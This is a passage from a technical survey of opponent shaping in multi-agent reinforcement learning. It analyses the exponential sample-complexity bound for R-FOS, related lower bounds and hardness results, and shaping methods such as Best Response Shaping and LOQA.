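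The share of players who must cooperate also matters. In the tragedy of the commons, at least three players had to cooperate, whether the group had four players or five. If everyone chooses at random, this happens 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so the larger group is more likely to discover the benefit of cooperation by chance.

Adding players also makes the meta-game larger, and the number of players appears in the exponent of the 2024 sample-complexity bound. Later methods may handle larger groups better. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which doesn't use the meta-game, as suitable for more than two agents.

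Souly and colleagues also trained several SHAPERs together. Each candidate in the evolution strategy was a group of SHAPERs, and members of different groups never met. In Snowdrift, welfare rose with the number of SHAPERs, since only one player has to clear the road and the SHAPERs could leave that to a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. SHAPERs in the majority exploited the naive learners so heavily that total welfare fell. In Stag Hunt and the tragedy of the commons, two SHAPERs in a group of three learned to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but SHAPERs in larger groups did not.

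## Why the 2024 sample-complexity bound is exponential

M-FOS and SHAPER trained on hundreds of millions of pairs of policies or inner episodes, but those figures depend on particular networks and optimisers. Fung and colleagues derived an upper bound on the number of samples that R-FOS, a simplified version of M-FOS, needs for any inner game with finitely many states and actions. R-FOS stores everything in tables and learns the meta-game with an older algorithm, R-MAX. R-MAX needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of states and actions of the game it learns. The bound for R-FOS is exponential because the meta-game has exponentially many states.

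The analysis covers only a shaper that trains against naive learners, not meta-self-play. Fung, Zhang and colleagues had already announced an exponential bound in an earlier version of the work, *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.

### How R-MAX explores

An agent that knows nothing about its environment has to decide when to try something new. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, solved this problem with optimism. Their agent keeps a model of the environment in which every state-action pair it has tried fewer than m times earns the highest possible reward forever. The agent then repeats the following steps:

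1. Work out the best plan according to the model and follow it.
2. On reaching a pair with fewer than m visits, record the reward and the next state.
3. When a pair reaches m visits, replace its optimistic entry with the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.

If the plan stays among pairs that the agent has already visited m times, the model is accurate and the agent earns roughly what it predicts. The model's only large errors are optimistic, so this prediction is at least about as high as the best return the agent could really get, and the plan must be nearly optimal. If the plan instead leads to a pair visited fewer than m times, the agent learns something about that pair, which can happen at most m times per pair.

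Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved the version of the result that Fung and colleagues use. Take an environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which R-MAX's policy is more than ε below the optimum is at most of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

leaving out logarithmic factors, which include the dependence on δ.

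The bound is the product of three quantities. The first is the number of visits each state-action pair needs, m, which is of order S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) and grows with S because the agent has to estimate the probabilities of up to S next states. The second is the number of pairs, SA. The third is the number of steps needed to reach an unfamiliar pair, which can be up to about 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) because a plan more than ε below the optimum may still have only a small chance of reaching such a pair soon. Strehl and colleagues add that one factor of S disappears if each action can lead to only a few different states.

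The bound limits the total number of poor steps, but it doesn't give a time by which the agent has finished learning, since some of those steps may come late.

### How R-FOS uses it

In R-FOS, every player's inner policy is a Q-table, which lists an estimated value for each state-action pair of the inner game. The co-player is an ordinary Q-learner that updates its table from the rewards it receives. The shaper is an R-MAX agent whose states are meta-states and whose actions are complete Q-tables.

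At each meta-step, the shaper picks the Q-table with the highest estimated long-run return and plays a batch of inner episodes with it. The co-player updates, and the shaper records its own return and the new meta-state. One step in R-MAX's bound is therefore a whole meta-step, so the number of moves is the bound multiplied by the number of episodes per batch and the number of moves per episode.

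The paper's pseudocode mistakenly sets all the shaper's initial estimates to 0, whereas the text and the proof give unfamiliar pairs the highest possible return. If the estimates started at 0, the shaper would have no reason to try anything else once it had found a policy with a positive return.

Fung and colleagues derive the bound for both kinds of meta-state, policy parameters (Case I) and histories of past play (Case II).

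### A grid over policies

R-MAX needs finitely many states and actions, but the entries of a Q-table can take any value in a range. Fung and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the possible tables and treat each table as a nearby grid point.

They first scale the rewards so that the return of an inner episode lies between 0 and 1. (In the prisoner's dilemma, we can do this by adding 3 to every payoff and dividing by three times the number of rounds.) Let |S| be the number of states in the inner game and |A| the number of actions each player has. A Q-table then has k = |S||A| entries, so it is a point in k-dimensional space, at most √k from the origin. If the grid consists of cubes with sides of length λ, the number of grid points needed to cover a ball of that radius is at most

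(2√k/λ + 1)^k.

This is the number of meta-actions. It is exponential in k because each additional entry multiplies the number of possible tables.

The ball is much larger than necessary. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs only 11 values per entry, or 11^k points for k entries. With ten entries, that is about 26 billion points, whereas the formula for the ball gives about 10¹⁸. A better grid would greatly lower the bound, but the bound would still be exponential in k.

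### The error that more samples can't remove

The grid also limits how good the learned policy can be. Except on the poor steps that the bound counts, Fung and colleagues guarantee that the shaper's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

ε + C₁λ/(1 − γ)² + C₂α/(1 − γ) + γC₃α/(1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest distance from any point to the grid, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the game. The term with C₁ is the difference between the best plan in the original meta-game and the best plan in the discretised one. The terms with C₂ and C₃ account for the slight differences between rewards and transitions at a grid point and those at nearby points.

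More samples reduce only ε. To reduce the other terms, the shaper needs a finer grid, which has many more points. The remaining gap is added to the shortfall and grows as γ approaches 1, although the paper's abstract describes it as a constant factor.

The gap can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return in the meta-game is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At λ = 0.1, the term with C₁ is 1,000C₁, so the guarantee is useless unless C₁ is below 0.1. Fung and colleagues prove that the constants exist but don't estimate them.

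The constants exist only if the meta-game is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in any player's policy causes only a small change in the shaper's return and in the probabilities of the next meta-state. This can fail for a Q-learner that always plays the action with the highest value, because a tiny change in its table can switch which action it plays when two values are almost equal. The co-player in Fung and colleagues' own experiment chose its actions this way.

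The 2024 analysis also assumes that the next meta-state has a bounded probability density, which means that its probability is spread over a range of values rather than concentrated on a single one. Taken literally, this can't hold in Case I, because the next meta-state includes the policy that the shaper has just chosen, and that part isn't random once chosen. This weakens the guarantee that a policy that does well in the discretised meta-game will also do well in the original one. It doesn't affect the number of grid points or R-MAX's bound for a finite environment.

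Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, avoided assuming smoothness by proving it for a particular kind of learner. Their Q-learner uses the softmax rule, which plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ is a positive number that controls how much the learner explores. Its play then changes gradually as its values change. They considered a single strategic player, or two with opposite interests, and proved that a grid changes the best achievable return by at most

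Δ√|B| · u / (τ(1 − γ)³).

Here Δ is the largest distance to a grid point, |B| is the number of action combinations available to the Q-learners, and u is the largest absolute payoff. Halving Δ halves the error bound. As τ approaches 0, the softmax rule approaches always playing the highest-valued action, and the error bound grows without limit. The strategic player in this work knows the game and the learning rule in advance, so the result bounds the grid's error, not the number of samples.

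### Case I: policy parameters as the meta-state

If the meta-state contains the Q-tables of all n players, it has nk dimensions. The same covering argument then gives at most

(2√(nk)/λ + 1)^(nk)

meta-states. Substituting the numbers of meta-states and meta-actions into R-MAX's bound gives

(2√(nk)/λ + 1)^(2nk) · (2√k/λ + 1)^k / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

The exponent nk, or n|S||A| in the paper's notation, appears doubled because R-MAX's bound contains the square of the number of states.

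The iterated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies has two players, five states and two actions, so k = 10. The table gives the results for a grid size of 0.1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions | 64.2¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Meta-states | 90.4²⁰ | 10³⁹ |
| Meta-states squared × meta-actions | 90.4⁴⁰ × 64.2¹⁰ | 10⁹⁶ |

This figure excludes the factors for ε and γ, which multiply it by another 10¹² when γ = 0.99 and the tolerance ε is 1, or 1% of the highest possible return. M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners in this game with about 4 × 10⁸ pairs of policies, so the bound does not predict how many samples a neural network needs.

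Adding a third player increases the exponent in two ways. The meta-state must include another Q-table, and each table gets larger because the previous round now has eight possible outcomes instead of four. Including the starting state, each table covers nine states and has 18 entries. The bound rises from about 10⁹⁶ to about 10²⁶⁹, again excluding the factors for ε and γ.

Even for a single round of matching pennies, where each Q-table has only two entries, the formulas give about 2.8 million meta-states and 860 meta-actions at a grid size of 0.1, or 2.4 billion pairs. R-MAX also has to record how often each meta-state follows each pair. Fung and colleagues found that the table for this version didn't fit in memory, so they tested only a simplified form of Case II.

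The number of learning steps doesn't appear in the exponent, because the co-player moves among the same grid points whether it makes ten updates or a hundred. A longer run affects the bound only through the discount factor γ, which must be higher for the shaper to take later returns into account. A discount factor of γ gives significant weight to roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) learning steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps and γ = 0.995 to about 200.

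Going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the bound by 2⁶ = 64 if ε stays the same, but by only 8 if ε stays the same fraction of the highest possible return. However, the grid error also grows with the horizon. To keep the term with C₁ at the same fraction of the highest return, the shaper has to halve λ whenever the number of steps doubles. In the prisoner's dilemma, halving λ multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵, because λ appears in the bound to the power of about −50. The bound therefore still grows polynomially with the number of learning steps, but the power can be very high and depends on the size of the inner game.

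### Case II: histories as the meta-state

A history is a list of the states and actions that the players have gone through. It is already discrete, so only the shaper's policies need a grid. If h is the total number of rounds in the history, Fung and colleagues count

(|S||A|)^(nh)

possible histories, where

h = rounds per inner episode × number of learning steps.

The bound becomes

(|S||A|)^(2nh) · (2√k/λ + 1)^k / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

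The number of learning steps is now in the exponent, so each further step multiplies the bound by |S||A| raised to the power of 2n times the number of rounds per inner episode. In matching pennies with one round per episode, this factor is 2⁴ = 16. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 10⁴ with one round per episode and 10⁴⁰⁰ with 100 rounds. Khan and colleagues used 100 episodes of 100 rounds in their matrix games, which gives a factor of 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ from histories alone.

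The published paper's intermediate theorem for Case II mistakenly gives the exponent as nh. The exponent should be 2nh, as in the final theorem, because R-MAX's bound contains the square of the number of states. The corresponding theorem in the appendix of Fung and colleagues' longer version also has 2nh.

The formula for h accounts for only one inner episode per learning step. If the co-player learns from a batch of episodes and the history includes all of them, the exponent must be multiplied by the batch size.

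In another respect, the formula overcounts, because it gives each player a separate list of states although all players are in the same state. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state is the outcome of the previous round, so a list of outcomes contains all the information. Each round has 4 possible outcomes, while the formula allows for 10² = 100 possibilities. If we count only outcomes, with one round per episode, each learning step multiplies the bound by 4² = 16 instead of 10,000, so the growth is slower but still exponential.

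Histories can be more efficient than Q-tables when they are short. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives fewer histories than grid points for the two Q-tables when the whole history has fewer than 20 rounds. As more rounds are added, the number of histories keeps growing, but the number of grid points stays the same.

### Many histories, few learners

The earlier ten-step example shows why histories are so much more numerous. In that example, tit-for-tat raised the learner's probability of cooperating, p, by 0.1, and defection lowered it by 0.1.

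With two choices at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and an eleventh step doubles this to 2,048. But p can take only 11 values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), however long the game lasts, so a shaper that sees p has 11 × 2 = 22 state-action pairs.

The difference arises because many histories leave the learner in the same condition. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat and then defects, p goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and back to 0.2. If it defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, p goes from 0.2 to 0.1 and back to 0.2. The learner will respond the same way from then on, so anything the shaper discovers after one of these histories also applies after the other. An R-MAX agent that treats histories as states can't use this, so it has to try both actions m times after each history, even when it has already learned how a learner with p = 0.2 responds to each action.

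The 22 pairs are enough if the shaper maximises a discounted return with no fixed end. If the game ends after exactly ten steps, the best action also depends on how many steps remain. For example, the best plan is to play tit-for-tat when p first reaches 0.8, but to defect when p is 0.8 again near the end. The shaper must therefore distinguish up to 11 × 10 situations, which makes up to 220 pairs. The next table compares this shaper with one that sees only its own past choices.

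| Learning steps | Possible plans | Pairs if the shaper sees its past choices | Pairs if it sees p and the steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 220 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 | 440 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 2.2 trillion | 880 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the last column but roughly squares the other two.

Arslantas and colleagues make the same point about Q-learners in general. The history of play grows without limit, but it has no further effect on what a Q-learner does once the learner's current values and the other players' next actions are known. The values can therefore replace the history as the state.

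The shaper doesn't have to see inside the learner to use them. In Arslantas and colleagues' method, the strategic player runs its own copy of the Q-learning rule. Whenever the learner plays an action, the copy moves that action's value towards the payoff the learner received:

Q ← Q + η(payoff − Q),

where η is the learner's step size. The copy stays exactly equal to the learner's own table. For this, the strategic player must observe all actions and know the payoffs, the learning rule, the step size and the starting values. R-FOS assumes much less knowledge, which is one reason it needs samples at all.

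### When growth in learning steps is exponential

The bound grows exponentially with the number of learning steps when the shaper's record covers all the steps so far and the shaper treats each distinct record as a separate state. If either condition fails, the exponent no longer depends on the number of learning steps.

A shaper that observes everything the co-player's next update depends on doesn't need a growing record. For a plain Q-learner, the Q-table is enough. Including the Adam optimiser's two running averages for each parameter triples the size of the co-player's part of the meta-state and so increases the exponent, but the exponent still doesn't grow from one learning step to the next.

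A record of fixed length has the same advantage. If the shaper remembers only the last w rounds, the number of possible records is exponential in w but doesn't depend on how long the co-player has been learning. Fung and colleagues' paper is ambiguous about the length of the record. At one point it describes the meta-state in Case II as the most recent trajectories of the inner game, which might mean only the latest episode. But the formula for h includes all the learning steps, which makes the bound grow exponentially with their number.

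A fixed-length record may leave out something important, but old events soon stop mattering for the Q-learner that Arslantas and colleagues studied. Suppose a shaper simulates the learner with the right learning rule but the wrong starting values. Each time the learner plays an action, the error in that action's value is multiplied by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, only about 0.5% of the error remains after 50 plays. A record that goes back that far is therefore almost as good as a complete one, provided the learner keeps playing all its actions.

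Other co-players could make a complete record necessary. For example, one might defect throughout a meta-episode of T steps and cooperate at the end only if the shaper's T choices match a secret sequence. With two choices per step, a shaper that sees only past play may have to try all 2ᵀ sequences, one per meta-episode, because each failure rules out only one. If the shaper could also see how many of its choices so far were correct, it would notice its first mistake immediately and know the right choice for that step next time, so it would need at most T + 1 meta-episodes.

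In all these cases, the bound remains exponential in the size of the shaper's meta-state. Showing the shaper the co-player's parameters replaces the number of learning steps in the exponent with the number of parameters. The resulting bound is manageable when the only parameter is p, but not when the co-player is a neural network with thousands of parameters.

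## How far experiment and theory support exponential growth

The bound for R-FOS gives a sufficient number of samples. It doesn't show whether R-FOS uses that many, or whether another method could use far fewer. Fung and colleagues ran one experiment on the first question. The evidence on the second comes from the training of M-FOS and SHAPER, and from theorems about related problems.

### The matching pennies test

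The inner game was a single round of matching pennies. The co-player was a Q-learner that updated its values after every round and played the action with the higher value. The shaper saw both players' moves from the last h rounds and chose heads or tails. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ʰ possible records of h rounds. By the formula for Case II, each extra round in the record should multiply the number of samples by 4² = 16.

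The experiments tested records of two, three and four rounds, with three training runs for each length. The average reward levelled off after roughly 16³, 16⁴ and 16⁵ meta-episodes, as predicted.

| Rounds in the record | Possible records | Meta-episodes to convergence | Meta-episodes per record and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 3 | 64 | 65,536 | 512 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |

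The last column matters because R-MAX's learning time depends largely on m, the number of visits it needs to each state-action pair. In the theory, m grows in proportion to the number of states, so the factor of 16 is a factor of 4 for the extra pairs times a factor of 4 for the extra visits to each pair. Fung and colleagues set the length of each run to 10 × m × the number of records, but they don't report m. If they chose m by this rule, they built the second factor into the experiment. With the same m throughout, we would expect growth closer to a factor of 4 per round.

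Three points also can't establish that the growth is exponential. If the number of meta-episodes grew as the eighth power of h, it would rise by the same factor of 256 between two rounds and four, but at three rounds it would be about 105,000 instead of 65,536. Fung and colleagues give their results only as approximate powers of 16, and the exponents for these two values differ by about a sixth.

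The paper concludes that, both in theory and in the experiment, the number of samples grows exponentially with the size of the inner game's state-action space. But the experiment varied only the length of the record, and the inner game had one state, two actions and two players throughout.

In the Case II formula, the history length h grows with each update the co-player makes. In the experiment, h was the length of a fixed window, and the co-player updated after every round whether the window held two rounds or four. The test therefore measures how sample complexity changes when more history is used, but not how it changes when the co-player learns for longer.

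Fung and colleagues also simplified the shaper's choices by having it pick one of two moves at each meta-step, whereas the full R-FOS picks a whole Q-table. Their experiment therefore did not test how the bound depends on the number of meta-actions. The shaper used the softmax rule because it worked better than always taking the action with the highest estimate, which is what R-MAX does in the theory. R-FOS needed too much memory to run Case I or any of the larger games from the M-FOS paper.

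A shaper could easily beat this co-player by keeping its own copy of the Q-learner's two values, as in the method of Arslantas and colleagues. It could then predict each move and win every round apart from ties. The million meta-episodes are needed to learn a separate response to each of 256 records, which shaping this co-player doesn't require.

### The bound and actual training budgets

An upper bound on the samples one algorithm needs does not show that other algorithms need that many. M-FOS and SHAPER used far fewer samples than the bound for R-FOS in the same games.

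| Training run | Shaper's input | Learning steps | Training used | Bound for R-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | Both policies | 100 | 420 million pairs of policies | 10⁹⁶ |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Record of play | 16 | 8 million inner episodes | 10²²⁰⁰⁰ |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Record of play | 100 | 100 to 500 million inner episodes | 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The bounds use a grid size of 0.1 and leave out the factors for ε and γ. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues used batches of 512 with 16 inner episodes each, and the total assumes the 1,000 updates in their code. The Coin Game bound assumes four possible moves and 1,458 arrangements of two players and a coin on the 3×3 board.

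In the first row, M-FOS sampled no play because Lu and colleagues computed every return exactly. The row shows how many pairs of policies M-FOS had to try, which is only part of what learning from experience requires. The other two rows involve actual play and show an even larger gap.

Even a better grid would contain far more pairs of meta-states and meta-actions than M-FOS tried. With 11 values for each probability in the prisoner's dilemma, there are 11¹⁰ meta-states and 11⁵ meta-actions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs. M-FOS tried one ten-millionth of that number, so it must have applied what it learned from some policies to others it had never encountered.

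### Why a neural network may need fewer samples

R-MAX stores a separate estimate for every pair, so visiting one pair does not change the estimates for its neighbours. The meta-policy of M-FOS is a network with only about 4,100 parameters, and each training update changes its response to almost every pair of policies. This approach, called function approximation, helps when similar situations need similar responses.

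A naive learner with exact gradients fits this description. Its update changes smoothly with both players' probabilities, so a small change in the shaper's policy has a small effect on what the learner does next. In the simplest case, where the update is a linear function of the ten probabilities, 11 noiseless observations are enough to determine it, whereas the grid has 26 billion points.

Smoothness alone can't explain the gap, because Fung and colleagues already assume that the meta-game is Lipschitz continuous and their bound is still exponential. For example, dividing each of ten probabilities into five intervals gives about 9.8 million cells. A smooth return could be flat everywhere except for a small rise inside one cell. Any method, with or without a neural network, would have to search about half of the cells on average to find that rise.

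The meta-game against a naive learner probably has much more structure than this. M-FOS's strategy of playing tit-for-tat first and exploiting the learner later depends mostly on how cooperative the learner is, and a network can represent it without treating all ten probabilities separately. This explanation is plausible, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Fung and colleagues tested it. One could test it by training the same kind of network on increasingly large inner games and measuring how quickly the number of samples needed grows.

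M-FOS also had an easier target. The bound is for finding a near-optimal policy, up to the grid error, in any inner game that meets the assumptions. Lu and colleagues only showed that M-FOS scores well, and it sometimes falls well short of the best policy, as it did against LOLA when trained with PPO. Finding the best policy could therefore still require many samples, despite the low budgets in the table.

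### What every method would need

To show that exponential growth is unavoidable, we need a lower bound, a proof that every method needs many samples in at least some cases. The co-player described earlier, which cooperates at the end only if the shaper's T choices match a secret sequence, provides such a case. If the sequence is random and the shaper sees only past play, N attempts succeed with probability at most N/2ᵀ. For an even chance of success over 40 steps, any shaper needs about 550 billion meta-episodes.

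Arguments of this kind show that decision problems with hidden information can require exponentially many samples. With even a weak hint about the hidden information, far fewer can be enough. Suppose that after each step the co-player cooperates with probability 0.6 if the shaper's choices have been right so far, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The shaper can then find the sequence one step at a time, repeating each step enough times to tell the two probabilities apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, 369 repetitions per step, or 14,760 meta-episodes in total, are enough to find all 40 steps with probability 95%.

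Naive learners constantly give such hints, because their moves depend on the policy they have learned so far. The hints can be incomplete, since play doesn't reveal how a learner would act in situations that never come up. The secret sequence therefore proves that some co-players are exponentially hard to shape from histories, but not that naive learners are among them.

Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, studied an opponent whose fixed strategy depends on the last m rounds. They proved that the number of samples needed to learn to play well against it must grow exponentially with m. With two actions per player, there are 4ᵐ possible histories of those rounds, and the opponent's response to one may be unrelated to its response to any other. The bound applies to every learning method, but the proof concerns an opponent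 that never learns. A Q-learner's response also depends on a long history, but only through the few values in its table.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the opponent's memory length, m, in advance. It runs a separate learner for each candidate length and drops those that do worse than their guarantees allow. The exponential term depends on the opponent's true memory length, not on the longest length considered. A shaper that doesn't know how much history it needs might benefit from the same approach.

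### A learner that never starts again

The lower bound closest to opponent shaping comes from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023). The paper constructs games in which a shaper needs a number of rounds exponential in its number of actions to earn nearly the Stackelberg value, the payoff from the best fixed commitment. The shaper knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. The learner is mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff has fallen well behind another's.

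In these games, the shaper has to find out how the learner responds to each of the shaper's actions. The learner has safe actions, which do reasonably well against a mixture of the shaper's actions and earn the shaper nothing. As long as its history is mixed, the learner plays a safe action, and the shaper doesn't find out how it responds to any particular action. To test an action, the shaper has to repeat it until it makes up a large enough share of the whole history, so each test takes longer than the last. If that share is half, each test doubles the total number of rounds. Testing 20 actions then takes about 500,000 rounds, and testing 40 takes about 550 billion.

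This result is a lower bound on the number of samples, and the other player really is learning. But it depends on two conditions that are absent from the M-FOS experiments, one of which is that the learner never restarts. M-FOS trains with a fresh co-player in every meta-episode, so it could test each action before a long history builds up. The lower bound is therefore more relevant to a shaper that has to learn from a single person or a system already in use.

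The other condition is that the learner forgets slowly. Brown and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of rounds is enough against learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of play, as long as no best response is confined to a tiny range of the shaper's strategies. Online gradient descent is one such learner. Naive learners also follow gradients, so they may be among the easier cases, although the guarantee doesn't automatically cover policies in a repeated game. In the games with safe actions, a polynomial number of rounds is also enough against no-swap-regret learners, which in hindsight would have gained almost nothing by replacing one action with another wherever they played it.

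A shaper can also accept a less ambitious goal. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, looked for a commitment that no small change would improve. Their method makes small changes to the history of play, so it avoids overturning the whole history for each test. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, its complexity is polynomial in the size of the game at a fixed accuracy, under some assumptions about the game's geometry. However, the complexity is exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

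### When planning is hard even with full knowledge

A problem can have high sample complexity without high computational complexity, and vice versa. Planning is trivial once a shaper knows the secret sequence, so the only difficulty is collecting enough samples to learn it. The theorems below concern the opposite case, in which a shaper that knows all the payoffs and the exact learning rule still can't plan efficiently.

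*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an exact method for finding the best plan in zero-sum games against replicator dynamics, a continuous-time learning rule. In general games, if the learner always plays the best response to the history so far, no algorithm can get within any chosen ε of the best plan in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε, unless P = NP.

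This left open whether an efficient planner could make its loss per round, compared with the best plan, shrink to zero. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) ruled this out for multiplicative weights, a standard rule that plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × its total past payoff). Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time planner must in some games lose at least a fixed amount per round. This holds even for very slow learners, with η as small as 1/T⁰·⁹⁹ over T rounds. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game in which a good enough plan would reveal a good tour.

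The theorem by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extends this to a broad class of mean-based learners, even when the shaper can randomise between actions. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing as many points as possible in a graph with no two joined by a line. In the game they build, the shaper first activates a point by influencing the learner's history, and later collects a reward for it. If the shaper activates two joined points, other actions become attractive to the learner and limit the reward. Planning well therefore requires choosing points well, which is known to be hard.

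These results cover opponent shaping when each inner episode is one round and the co-player updates after every round. They also limit methods such as M-FOS that train in a simulator, where the computer has to generate every sample. If such a method always found a near-optimal plan with polynomially many samples and polynomial computation for each, it would solve these planning problems efficiently, which is impossible unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. The theorems don't show which must grow faster than polynomially, the number of samples or the computation per sample.

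The theorems also apply only to the hardest cases. The games in the proofs are specially constructed and get larger as the number of rounds increases, so the theorems don't show that a fixed game such as the prisoner's dilemma is hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the difficulty would survive small random changes to the payoffs. They prove that in zero-sum games, a shaper can do nearly as well as possible against any no-regret learner by simply playing the best response to the learner's current strategy in each round. Fung and colleagues tested R-FOS only in matching pennies, which is zero-sum.

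The question is also open for ordinary projected gradient descent, in which the learner takes a gradient step from its current strategy. It is the closest of the learning rules in this work to the naive learners that M-FOS faced in the prisoner's dilemma.

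## Shaping through the opponent's action values instead of its learning steps, since 2024

In 2024, a group at the Mila institute in Montreal, which included the developers of MeVa, published three shaping methods: Best Response Shaping, LOQA and Advantage Alignment. These methods model how a co-player will act once it has adapted to the shaper's policy, without following how it learns. The shaper gains influence by changing which actions are worthwhile for the co-player. The methods have no meta-state or meta-policy, so the bound for R-FOS doesn't apply to them. They also have a narrower goal than M-FOS, since they look for one good policy rather than a sequence of policies.

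### A network that plays the best response

In the Good Shepherd, for each variant of the shaper's policy, a new participant has to learn from scratch. Best Response Shaping replaces these participants with a single neural network, the detective. Aghajohari and colleagues train it to play the best response, the policy with the highest return, to whatever policy the agent uses. Once the detective can do this for many policies, it can respond to a new one without further learning.

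The detective needs information about the agent's policy, but reading thousands of network weights would raise the same difficulty as in MeVa. Instead, before the detective moves, the program simulates each available action, followed by a few turns of random moves against the agent. The action's score is the detective's average return, and the scores become part of the detective's input. In the Coin Game, the program uses 16 simulations of four turns each. If the agent retaliates against theft, stealing a coin gets a low score.

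Training alternates between the two networks. The detective improves its return against past versions of the agent, slightly altered for variety. The agent then plays against the detective and follows the gradient

E[ R₁ · Σₜ ( ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ, π₁) ) ],

where R₁ is the agent's return, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and aₜ and bₜ are the moves of the agent and the detective. In M-FOS, the co-player's part of the gradient vanishes because it doesn't contain the shaper's parameters. Here it remains, because the detective's moves depend on the simulations and the simulations depend on the agent's policy.

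Aghajohari and colleagues first tried the idea in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where a program can find the best response by search. The agent learned to defect in the first round and then copy its co-player's previous move. A best responder treats this agent the same way as tit-for-tat. It cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last, when the agent can no longer retaliate. The payoffs used in this report give the following six-round totals, with the agent's total listed first.

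| Agent's policy | Against a best responder | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8, −5 | −6, −6 |
| Defect first, then copy | −7, −7 | −12, −12 |

An agent that defects first earns one more point from a best responder, but two such agents defect in every round. To prevent this, Aghajohari and colleagues also trained the agent to raise its return against a copy of itself, and it then learned ordinary tit-for-tat. They prove that in a symmetric game this extra objective is equivalent to training both copies on the sum of their rewards.

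"Best Response Shaping" compared its agents in the 3×3 Coin Game with POLA, which differentiates through a co-player's update. Two Best Response Shaping agents playing each other averaged 0.33 per move, close to the 0.34 of full cooperation, while two POLA agents averaged 0.23. POLA did better against a co-player that takes every coin, scoring −0.03 compared with −0.11 for Best Response Shaping. The main test approximated a best responder with a tree search that could simulate games against the agent's actual policy. The tree search cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents, but it stole coins from the POLA agents and earned more than it would have by cooperating.

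These results come from three training runs of Best Response Shaping and six of POLA. A Best Response Shaping run took 48 hours on half of an A100 GPU. Aghajohari and colleagues tested the method only with two players and warn that the detective may need to train against a wider variety of policies in more complex games.

### LOQA and the softmax assumption

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA) does without the detective. It assumes that the co-player follows the softmax rule,

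π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where Q₂(s, b) is the co-player's action value and the sum covers all its possible actions b′. The shaper can influence Q₂ because the co-player's return from an action depends on how the shaper responds to it.

This assumption adds a term to the policy gradient. As in the derivation for M-FOS, taking the logarithm of an episode's probability gives separate terms for each player's actions. A naive learner treats π₂ as fixed, so the co-player's terms vanish. With the softmax rule, π₂ depends on the shaper's policy through Q₂, which leaves

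∇V₁ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ( ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ],

where A₁(t) is the shaper's advantage at time t. LOQA differentiates only the value of the action that the co-player took, because the episode provides no sample of the others. The derivative of the softmax rule is then

∇ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ) = (1 − π₂(bₜ | sₜ)) · ∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ).

The shaper can estimate ∇Q₂ with an ordinary policy gradient that uses the co-player's rewards instead of its own. This estimate requires no second derivatives and no model of the co-player's next update.

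The two-round example from the discussion of LOLA shows the effect. The shaper cooperates in the second round with probability a if the co-player cooperated in the first, and with probability b if it defected. Apart from a constant, the co-player's action values are −1 + 2γa for cooperating and 2γb for defecting, so it cooperates with probability

q = σ(−1 + 2γ(a − b)),

where σ is the same function as in the Logistic Game. If a and b are both 0.5 and γ = 0.96, q is about 0.27. The derivative of the shaper's return is then +0.50 for a and −1.46 for b, so the shaper moves towards tit-for-tat.

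In this example, LOLA raises a only if the co-player's assumed step size is above 1/8. LOQA has no step size, but its result depends on how strongly the co-player responds to its action values. If we multiply those values by β before applying the softmax rule, the shaper raises a only when β is above about 0.42. At lower β, the co-player's choices are closer to random and respond too little to its action values for the shaper to benefit from influencing them.

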